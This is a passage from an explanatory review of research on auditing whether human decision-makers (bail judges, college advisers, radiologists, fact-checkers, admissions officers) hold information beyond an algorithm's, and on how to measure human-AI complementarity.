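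The comparison with random release is much less certain, and the judges' choices may on average have been about as good as random ones. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points. It falls to 41% without an adjustment for differences between shifts and rises to 92% when a more flexible curve replaces the straight line. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, which is lower than the 15.9% among those the judges did release. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. That would be surprising, because 42% of the detained defendants had scores in the range where the algorithm recommends detention, and 29% of the released defendants in that range did commit misconduct. However, the 14.7% and 15.9% aren't strictly comparable, since only the 14.7% adjusts for shifts, and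 it has a standard error of 1 point.

A judge who does worse than random may still have private information but use it badly. To look for that information, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with models of the judges' own decisions.

### Comparing judges with models of themselves

They first divided the judges into two groups. The "high-skill" group contains the 19 judges whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous because it includes a judge who is 85% likely to be worse, and the group is about three times as large as the 10% who beat the algorithm. The other 43 judges form the "low-skill" group.

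For each group, the researchers trained a model to predict release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, as psychologists did with clinicians in judgemental bootstrapping. They then ranked defendants by predicted chance of release, simulated releasing as many as each judge had, and estimated the misconduct rate by the same extrapolation. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

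| Difference in misconduct rate | All 62 judges | 19 high-skill judges | 43 low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges minus algorithm | +2.4 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Models of the judges minus algorithm | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Judges minus models of the judges | +1.9 | −1.7 | +2.8 |

The two models performed almost equally well, which suggests that both groups of judges use the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. But when high-skill judges departed from their usual pattern, these departures lowered misconduct by 1.7 points, so they seem to reflect useful private information. Departures by low-skill judges raised misconduct by 2.8 points, which means that noise outweighed any useful information in them.

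Luck could explain part of this contrast. The researchers sorted the judges by how their cases turned out, so a lucky judge was more likely to end up in the high-skill group, and the same luck would make that judge's departures from the model look successful. But luck shouldn't carry over from one set of cases to the next, and when Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, much of the gap persisted. Judges whose predicted gap, based on their earlier cases, was 1 point higher had a gap 0.69 points higher on average in their later cases.

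It is less clear what the high-skill judges knew. Judges in this city generally decide from a written report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. The report contains several facts that the algorithm ignores, such as whether the defendant is homeless or has a telephone, and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. If these facts explained the high-skill judges' success, adding them to the model should have closed most of its gap with the judges, but the gap narrowed only from 1.74 to 1.67 points. The judges may have used details that the researchers didn't code, or combined the facts in ways the model missed.

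The noise is easier to trace. Among defendants with the same risk score and similar records, low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release those with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges were 3 points less likely, although the researchers found that such an address does little to predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also seem to have reacted to other people's crimes. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed, though the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

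A survey hints at what the better judges pay attention to. Twenty-eight of the 62 judges rated the importance of 19 factors in their decisions to require money bail. High-skill judges and the others gave similar weight to the algorithm's inputs. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to give above-median weight to other facts about a defendant's situation, such as mental health, addiction and financial resources, and 19 points less likely to give it to race and gender. With so few judges, both differences are near the borderline of statistical significance. The survey also asked about imposing bail rather than releasing people, and judges may not know or admit what sways them. Still, the answers suggest which facts a court could start recording to test whether they improve the algorithm.

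### What the judges were trying to achieve

These comparisons all assume judges release people in order of how likely they think misconduct is. The law in this city supports that assumption because it requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. If judges have other aims, a positive Δ still means they did worse by the legal standard, but it doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged the risk.

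Angelova and colleagues tested whether other preferences could explain why judges did worse than the algorithm. To allow for judges who care more about new crimes than about missed court dates, they compared results on new arrests alone, where 89% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did worse. Judges who did better on misconduct also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release, which is evidence against the explanation that judges accept more misconduct in exchange for racial fairness. To allow for thresholds that differ between kinds of defendant, the researchers also compared results within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. None of these checks covers preferences that depend on unrecorded facts, such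 as sympathy for the single parents in Rambachan and Ludwig's example.

Other research suggests that judges do respond to more than risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour soon after. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An auditor who pools the two periods would see a judge treating similar people differently and might blame poor judgement.

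Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for going against it, perhaps because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A judge influenced in this way would apply one threshold to people just below the algorithm's cut-off and another to people just above it. This would pull the judge's ranking towards the algorithm's and hide some of the judge's disagreement with the algorithm, whether or not the judge was right.

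### Advice that changes the outcome

The bail study also treats misconduct as a fixed fact about each defendant that release only reveals. But judges can attach conditions to release. At the same risk score, the high-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. If these conditions prevent misconduct, a judge could do better than the algorithm without being any better at choosing whom to release.

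The problem is unavoidable in college advising, because advisers are trying to change what happens to their students. Schechtman and colleagues studied a trial of intensive advising, supported by an algorithm that flagged students at risk. At Georgia State University, 520 students received this advising and 517 received ordinary advising. Six years later, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the intensively advised group. There was no significant benefit at the ten other institutions in the trial. The Georgia State result is evidence that the programme worked there, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' own judgement.

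In one case from the advisers' notes, a student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, and the adviser made sure all the student's classes were close together. A good semester afterwards wouldn't be enough to show that the adviser had expertise, because the student might have done just as well without the new timetable, or the adviser might give everyone the same one.

Schechtman and colleagues therefore define "expertly targeted action" with three requirements. Let D = 1 if the adviser takes the action, Y = 1 if the student then does well, and U = 1 if the student has the health condition. do(D = 1) means that someone sets D to 1, as in an experiment, instead of observing that it is 1. The action is expertly targeted for a student with recorded features X and the health condition if it meets all three requirements.

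1. It is effective, so the student is more likely to do well with it than without it: Pr(Y = 1 | do(D = 1), X, U = 1) > Pr(Y = 1 | do(D = 0), X, U = 1).
2. It is targeted, so the adviser is more likely to take it because of the health condition: Pr(D = 1 | do(U = 1), X) > Pr(D = 1 | do(U = 0), X).
3. Its effect is heterogeneous, so it improves the chance of doing well by more when U = 1 than when U = 0.

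The third condition rules out actions that would help everyone equally. An adviser who recommends an easy course to students with a health condition may raise their grades, but if the course would raise anyone's grades just as much, the adviser's knowledge of their health added no benefit.

### Two advisers with identical records

An auditor who sees only X, D and Y can't tell whether an action meets the definition. Schechtman and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that produce the same data, only one of which involves expert targeting. Setting the probability p in their proof to one half gives the following example, in which two advisers each have 800 students with identical recorded features.

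Half of the first adviser's 800 students have a need that doesn't appear in the records. The adviser notices it and helps all 400 of them, and they all succeed. The adviser also helps 200 of the other 400, chosen at random, and 100 of those succeed. Nobody succeeds without help. The second adviser's students have no hidden needs. This adviser helps 600 of them, chosen at random, and five in six of those succeed.

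| | Helped and succeeded | Helped and failed | Not helped and succeeded | Not helped and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser, students with the need | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First adviser, other students | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| First adviser, total | 500 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Second adviser, total | 500 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

The first adviser meets all three conditions when helping students with the need. The second has no private information to use. Their totals are identical, so collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

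The university could tell the two advisers apart by choosing at random which students to help. The success rate of students who got help would then fall from 83% to 75% for the first adviser, because fewer of them would need it, and stay at 83% for the second. The trial at Georgia State can't provide this comparison because it randomly assigned students to the whole programme and left each piece of advice to the adviser.

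### What the adapted test found

ExpertTest can still narrow the possibilities. If an adviser's advice helps predict a student's results once X is fixed, then the advice changes the outcome for some students, or something outside X influences who receives it, or both. The test would flag the second adviser in the example only because the advice changes outcomes. With enough data, the test will also detect expert targeting, unless the effect of the advice exactly cancels the effect of the hidden need.

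The advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of advice they gave at each meeting. Schechtman and colleagues paired students in the same semester who had similar features when they enrolled, and swapped the advice within pairs. The two outcomes were an average grade of at least 3.5 that term and enrolment in the next term. They tested for both better and worse results, and five kinds of advice passed after they corrected for the number of tests.

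| Advice | Outcome | Discordant pairs in which the advised student did better | Discordant pairs in which the advised student did worse | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | High grades | 70 | 41 | 0.040 |
| Recommended schedule | Enrolled next term | 24 | 8 | 0.040 |
| Schedule an appointment | High grades | 45 | 76 | 0.040 |
| Deal with problems progressing in the degree | High grades | 35 | 63 | just under 0.050 |
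| Correct the course schedule | High grades | 32 | 55 | just under 0.050 |

No kind of advice given in the first year was significantly related to whether students were still enrolled or had graduated after four years.

The researchers matched students only on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades, test scores and family finances. The university also records grades and credits every term, which an algorithm could use. If an adviser looked up a student's poor results from the previous term and told the student to make an appointment, the test could wrongly count those results as information that no algorithm had. The matched pairs weren't identical even on the enrolment data, which adds to the risk of false alarms.

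### Help that looks like harm

For three of the five kinds of advice, the students who received it did worse than their matches. Bad advice could explain this, but so could good advice given to students who were already in trouble.

An adviser has 100 students with the same recorded features and learns that 20 of them are dealing with a family emergency. Without help, 20% of those 20 would get high grades, compared with 60% of the other 80. The adviser helps the 20 students, which doubles their chance of high grades to 40%. In the records, 40% of the advised students and 60% of the others get high grades. Another adviser produces the same records by giving bad advice. This adviser's 100 students have no emergencies and a 60% chance of high grades, but the advice lowers that chance to 40% for 20 students picked at random.

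For this reason, Schechtman and colleagues test for a relationship in either direction, whereas Alur and colleagues' original test looks only for decisions that match the outcomes better than chance. A physician's prediction is worse if it is the opposite of what happens, but an adviser who concentrates on struggling students should expect many of them to have poor results.

The advisers' notes give some support to the more favourable explanation. When advisers gave a reason for telling a student to schedule an appointment, it was usually that the student had missed one, had never made one or seemed disengaged (109 times in the 157 notes that gave a reason). In other notes, advisers mentioned students who had unpaid fees or no permanent home. Advisers who suggested a change of schedule often wrote that the student was taking too many or too few courses, or was struggling in one of them. These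 are plausible signs of trouble that enrolment data would miss, but a computer system could easily record some of them, such as missed appointments. An algorithm that had this information might flag the same students.

The notes also provide a less interesting explanation for one of the positive results. Students were more likely to enrol the next term if an adviser had recommended a schedule, but in all 243 notes that gave a reason for discussing schedules, the reason was that the student had asked. A student who asks which courses to take next term is probably planning to come back. Schechtman and colleagues call this nuisance confounding. Advisers may still have used expertise to decide what to put in the schedules, and 81 notes describe adapting one to a particular student, as with the nearby classrooms. The test can't detect that expertise because it records only whether the adviser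 recommended a schedule.

Advisers worked on a degree plan more often than they gave any other kind of advice, but only six notes explain why.

### Were two-thirds of the actions expert?

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three actions by the advisers were "plausibly 'expertly targeted'". They count every use of the five kinds of advice that passed, or 5,615 of 8,385 recorded uses (67%). But a pass means only that some uses of that kind of advice were related to outcomes in ways the matched features don't explain. If an adviser tailored 100 degree plans to what students had said and completed the other 1,710 routinely, all 1,810 would count.

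The total also depends heavily on which kinds of advice pass, and several do so only in some versions of the analysis.

| Uses counted | Number | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| All five kinds of advice | 5,615 | 67% |
| Leaving out recommended schedules | 4,014 | 48% |
| Only appointments and progress problems | 1,701 | 20% |
| Only appointments | 1,035 | 12% |

There is a strong case for leaving out recommended schedules. Advisers recommended one to most students by default, so the recommendation is hard to call targeted under the researchers' own definition. The result is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis excludes students of one adviser whose records were unreliable (p = 0.16), although the study describes the results as unchanged. In that check, the p-values for grades match those in the main analysis to six decimal places for all 20 kinds of advice. This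 is hard to explain if the researchers reran the random swaps on fewer students, so the check may provide no evidence about the other four results.

Advice to schedule an appointment and advice about progress problems both passed the test at every grade cut-off the researchers tried, from 2.75 to 4.0. When they added students whose transfer status was unknown, advice about progress problems no longer passed (p = 0.20). Only the advice to schedule an appointment passed every version of the test on that term's grades. It is also the advice that most often followed a missed appointment.

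The 67% isn't an upper limit on expertise either. The test has little power for rare advice, because few pairs differ in whether they received it. Advisers referred students to disability services only twice, so the test could not have detected expertise there.

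## Reading decisions made after the human has seen the AI's answer

The bail judges and the college advisers had seen an algorithm's output before they acted, so the auditors were studying final decisions (D₂). A final decision mixes what the overseer knew with what they learned from the AI. Suppose a radiologist sees an AI's estimate that a patient has an 80% chance of disease and also reports 80%. The radiologist may have reached that figure independently, started at 60% and moved up, or copied the number. They may also have looked less carefully at the scan because an answer was already on the screen, and so never picked up some of the private information that an auditor is looking for.

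An auditor who has only final decisions can still detect the overseer's private information. If the AI's output A depends only on the recorded features X, copying it can't make the final decision D₂ more informative once X is fixed, so ExpertTest works as before. If the AI also uses data that the auditor lacks, such as the scan itself, the auditor has to hold A fixed too, because otherwise a radiologist who copies the AI will appear to have private information. In either case, a null result may mean only that the overseer deferred to the AI.

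### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a formula for how much AI assistance helps. Let D₂ be the overseer's final probability, and p* the best probability given everything available to the overseer and the AI. Under the quadratic score, the paper's main theorem becomes

benefit of assistance = [R(X, U, A) − R(X, U)] − average of (p* − D₂)²

The bracketed value is how much the AI's output is worth to someone who already has the overseer's information and uses both perfectly. The last term is the penalty for using them imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the bracketed value, assistance makes the overseer's decisions worse.

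One way to incur the penalty is correlation neglect, or treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. A radiologist and an AI examine the same scan, rely on the same shadow, and each put the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as independent confirmation, they multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because both estimates rest on the same shadow.

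Here the AI adds nothing, so the bracket is zero, and the penalty is (0.80 − 0.94)², or about 0.02. The radiologist's expected squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.18. If surgery made sense only above 90%, the radiologist would now operate when they shouldn't. An auditor who saw only the two numbers might also conclude that the radiologist had noticed something the AI missed.

The paper extends this to partial overlap, with a model in which the overseer and the AI each average some of the clues in a common pool. Suppose the overseer has 20 clues and the AI has 10, eight of which the overseer also has. Suppose too that what everyone knows in advance is worth another 20 clues, and that the average squared error without any clues is 1. Without the AI's estimate, the overseer's error is 0.500. Using the estimate perfectly would lower the error to 0.493, but treating it as independent would raise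 it to 0.528.

In this model, an AI always helps such an overseer if fewer than half of its clues overlap with theirs, but a weak AI does harm if more than half do. At 80% overlap, the AI in the example would need more than 24 clues to help.

The theorem compares the assisted overseer with one who uses their own knowledge perfectly when working alone. Most people don't, so an AI can also help by correcting mistakes they would make alone. An auditor who uses people's actual first decisions as the baseline may find a larger benefit than the formula gives.

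### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people use an AI's estimates in fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants saw this estimate after the researchers had calibrated it, and they could search the web. They earned more money for accurate answers.

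Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who see the estimate | Accuracy of following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People contributed useful information when the AI was unsure, but gave its estimate too little weight when it was confident. They may have doubted the AI or trusted themselves too much. To separate these two faults, the researchers compared people's reports with and without the AI's estimate, and worked out how accurate people would have been without each one. Perfect use of both sources would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Removing people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised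 it by 1.7 points, and removing their neglect of the AI by only 0.1. As a sign of their overconfidence, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

Seeing the AI's estimate also reduced participants' effort. When they saw it in the second stage, they spent 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3, and were 6 percentage points less likely to say they had consulted an outside source. The effect was larger when the AI was confident.

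This loss of effort had little effect on what people knew overall. But for statements that the AI rated as less than 25% likely to be true, the researchers estimate that it lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by 2.7 percentage points. They assume that time, clicks on a search link and self-reported use of outside sources capture all the relevant effort. These measures would miss the lost effort of someone who stopped thinking but left the page open.

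### Assistance added little to a good division of labour

The second stage compared five ways of dividing the work, using new participants and 40 statements each. The table shows four of them along with full automation.

| Who decides | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
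| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | not a separate test |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's estimate raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, seeing its estimates raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Its estimates contained little information about the remaining cases because it was unsure about them.

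The predictions come from a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly when the AI's estimate is x. Agarwal and colleagues call V a "sufficient statistic" because, under their assumptions, a designer who knows V and how often the AI gives each estimate can calculate the accuracy of any such division of labour. The designer doesn't need to know why people respond as they do.

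This is different from a sufficient statistic in Fisher's sense, and V doesn't summarise what people privately know. Two groups could both see an estimate of 80% and be right 74% of the time, which gives them the same V(0.8). People in the first group know nothing about the statements and follow the AI at random nine times out of ten. People in the second ignore the AI and use their own independent evidence, which is right 74% of the time whether or not the statement is true. An auditor learns nothing from the first group's answers, because the chance that the statement is true stays at 80% whatever they say. In the second group, an answer of "true" raises that chance to 92% and "false" lowers it to 58%.

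As AI improves, V is still useful for deciding when to involve people. The researchers combined it with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. The best division of labour would send 13.9% of statements to people, but it would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to an estimate from Sol as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked involved wrong or ambiguous labels.

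### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The average opinion of five experienced chest specialists counted as the correct answer.

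The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their reports about 18% closer to those predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

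AI assistance improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened it when the AI was unsure. In the researchers' best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and mistakenly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Reduced effort is a less likely explanation, because radiologists took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions.

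The fact-checking study compares radiologists and fact-checkers using a model that adds the AI's log-odds to the person's own, with a weight on each. Someone with independent evidence should give both a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's log-odds and 0.87 for their own, and the fact-checkers' were 0.8 and 1.6. The next table applies these weights to a case in which both answers are equally likely beforehand.

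| Own evidence | AI's estimate | Best answer if the two are independent | Radiologists' weights | Fact-checkers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 83% | 97% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 25% |

Professionals and amateurs both stick to their own view when they disagree with the AI, but for different reasons. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice.

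An auditor needs to know these weights to subtract the AI's contribution from a final decision. Suppose a radiologist reports a 30% chance of disease after seeing an AI estimate of 80%. An auditor who assumes that the radiologist combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence correctly would infer that the radiologist's evidence alone pointed to about 10%. The estimated weights give 20% instead, so the auditor would have overstated how strongly that evidence pointed away from disease.

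### Do reviewers follow the score?

People's final decisions may closely track an AI's output even when they are not following it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether admissions officers at a selective American university were following a model's scores. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict admission. The models were similarly accurate but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

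Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to be admitted. But when the two models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Most of this relationship therefore seems to arise because officers and models rate the same applicants highly. An auditor who had only the final decisions could easily have mistaken this agreement for deference to the models.

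The result doesn't rule out some influence. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so 0.42 points is a relative increase of about a tenth, and the confidence interval extends to about a quarter. The breakdown by size of disagreement is less reassuring than the study suggests, because its table reverses the signs for cases where the first model gave the higher score. With the signs corrected, showing the higher score raised admission by roughly 1.7 points when the scores differed by two or three, but lowered it by about 4 points when they differed by five. This pattern is hard to interpret, and much of it may be due to chance.

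Even reviewers who override the AI may not do so in the right cases. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the opposite among child-welfare hotline workers, who were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers may have had information that exposed the errors. An override rate alone can't distinguish these groups, so an auditor has to check whether overrides are more common where the AI is wrong.

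*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If so, judges' final decisions may often be close to what they would have decided without the aid. But larger changes in opposite directions can average out to a small effect, as they did for the radiologists.

### Recording a decision before the AI's output appears

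Auditing is easier if the organisation plans for it when choosing how to record decisions. The main options differ in what an auditor can learn from them and how much they disrupt the work.

| What the organisation records | What an auditor can learn | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions only | Whether D₂ adds information to X and A | No extra work, but knowledge, deference and reduced effort remain mixed together |
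| A first decision, then a final one | What D₁ adds to X and A, and how each decision changes | Takes more time, and a second look may change the decision even without the AI |
| Decisions with the output shown in a random sample of cases | The average effect of showing the output, and what unaided decisions contain | Some cases go without AI help, and no single case has both decisions |

The first decision (D₁) comes closest to showing what the overseer knew, although a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure they were. With the second decision (D₂) as well, an auditor can see whether people change their minds in the right cases. But the change from D₁ to D₂ doesn't reflect only the AI's effect, because people may also notice something new when they look at a case again, or resist changing an answer they have already given.

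The radiology study used three designs to deal with these problems. In one, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones, but the researchers couldn't compare how the same person read the same patient with and without the AI. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, which gave them time to forget. This took four times as many readings and required a partner hospital system that could keep its radiologists in the study for months. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, which was quicker but mixed the effect of the AI with that of a second look. On average, AI assistance had similar effects on accuracy in all three designs, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of readings affected accuracy.

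People may also distort their first decisions if they know how those decisions will be used. Suppose a hospital averages the physician's probability with the AI's. A physician who believes the risk is 70% and expects the AI to say 50% can bring the average to 70% by reporting 90%. The fact-checking study avoids systems that collect a human's view first, partly because of this problem. A hospital can reduce the incentive by using first decisions only for the audit, or by rewarding their accuracy with a proper scoring rule.

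### Showing the output at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores with a recommendation. The analysis covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

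Randomizing whether the human sees the AI's score partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly hides the score in 1,000 cases and shows it in another 1,000.

| | Released without cash bail | Of those, misconduct | Of those, no misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 750 | 150 | 600 |
| Score shown | 760 | 145 | 615 |

Showing the score led to five fewer harmful releases. Because the court assigned cases at random, about the same number of people in each group would have behaved well if released. With the score shown, 15 more of them were released, so 15 fewer people needlessly faced cash bail. Altogether, showing the score prevented about 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. The auditor can calculate this difference but not the total number of mistakes in either group, because nobody knows how many people needlessly faced cash bail.

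In Dane County, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they didn't see it and 75.5% when they did. So the recommendation changed some decisions, but showing it did not significantly reduce mistakes. An auditor who had only the decisions judges made with the recommendation would have counted overrides in 24.5% of cases, without learning that unaided judges disagreed with the PSA in 30.1%.

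The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only set limits on how well it would have done. The uncertainty comes from people whom the PSA would have released but the judge did not. The researchers still found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. This doesn't contradict the evidence that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, because that comparison held the release rate fixed. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judges required it in about 25%, so some of the PSA's extra mistakes may reflect a stricter cut-off rather than a worse ranking of risk.

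These results depend on two further assumptions. The first is that showing the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result. The second is that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how judges decide the others. Restricting the analysis to first arrests makes this more plausible, but a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases could still learn which facts it emphasises and start to use them in every case. Decisions made with and without the PSA would then become more alike, and the trial's estimate of the PSA's effect would be too small.

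The cases without the output are the most useful to an auditor who wants to learn what overseers know, because they provide unaided decisions to compare with X and A without anyone having to decide twice. A hospital could do the same by hiding the AI's output in a small random share of cases. But it would need enough of these cases to find discordant pairs, and it may be reluctant to withhold an AI that clearly helps patients.

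Even a decision made before the output appears may not show what the overseer would have known without an AI. A radiologist who expects an AI's answer in a few seconds may search the scan less thoroughly, since the AI may catch what they miss. Their first decision would then understate what they could have found alone. To check, a hospital could tell radiologists at the start of some randomly chosen cases that no AI output will follow, and compare their accuracy in those cases with the accuracy of their first decisions in the rest. If they are more accurate when they expect no output, then expecting it makes their first decisions less accurate.

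## What an audit can claim about humans and AI doing better together

An auditor who has unaided decisions, the AI's output and the outcomes can make several claims about what the overseer contributes. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | The overseer's decisions help to predict outcomes even when the auditor already has the AI's output | Decisions, outcomes and a conditioning set |
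| Possible gain | Ideal use of both would beat ideal use of either alone | The same, plus a payoff |
| Actual gain | The overseer and the AI together do better than either alone (complementary performance) | Results for the human, the AI and the pair on comparable cases |
| Lasting gain | The pair will still do better after a stronger AI replaces this one | The same comparison with the new AI |

The order is a guide to how much evidence a claim needs, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, an AI's warning might prompt a physician to ask about blood thinners, and the pair could then do better even though the physician's unaided decisions added nothing.

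### One set of answers, four claims

Suppose an overseer and an AI separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 650 | 150 |
| AI wrong | 100 | 100 |

Across 1,000 cases, the AI is right 80% of the time and the overseer 75%. The AI is right in 650 of the 750 cases where they agree (87%), but in only 150 of the 250 where they disagree (60%). The overseer's answers therefore add information about where the AI is less reliable.

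The AI got 800 of the 1,000 questions right, and only the overseer got another 100 right. The pair could reach 90% only if someone knew which of them was right whenever they disagreed. If the auditor has only their answers, and the rates are the same for "yes" and "no", the best policy is to always follow the AI, because it is right in most disagreements. Accuracy then stays at 80%, no better than the AI alone.

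A hospital would also be wrong to conclude from this that the overseer is redundant. Suppose the overseer had marked each answer "sure" or "unsure", and had been right in 42 of the 60 disagreements marked "sure". Following the overseer in only those 60 cases would give 800 + 42 − 18 = 824 right answers. As with the radiologist who had four levels of belief, the overseer had useful knowledge that the yes-or-no record did not capture.

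Now the overseer sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. They override the AI 120 times, correcting 50 mistakes and introducing 70. The pair gets 780 right, which is better than the overseer alone but worse than the AI alone. It would be true to say that AI assistance raised accuracy by three points, but the pair made no actual gain as the table defines it.

Suppose a new AI answers correctly every question the old one did and 100 more, including 80 that only the overseer had got right. The overseer's original answers could then correct at most 20 of the new AI's mistakes, however good the evidence from auditing the old AI was.

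### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and so could show an actual gain. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. They compared these using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

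On average, human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, pairs showed a gain of 0.46 where humans outperformed the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI outperformed humans. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

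In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The loss therefore applies mostly to that way of working, and it doesn't show that people had nothing to add. The test is also slightly harsh, because the better of two measured averages is probably somewhat inflated by chance.

Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, and all of it predates the second half of 2023. The result also varied within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022–23.

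The same team has since built a synthesis of generative AI studies that AI agents update automatically. As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone, and in these the pair did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20.

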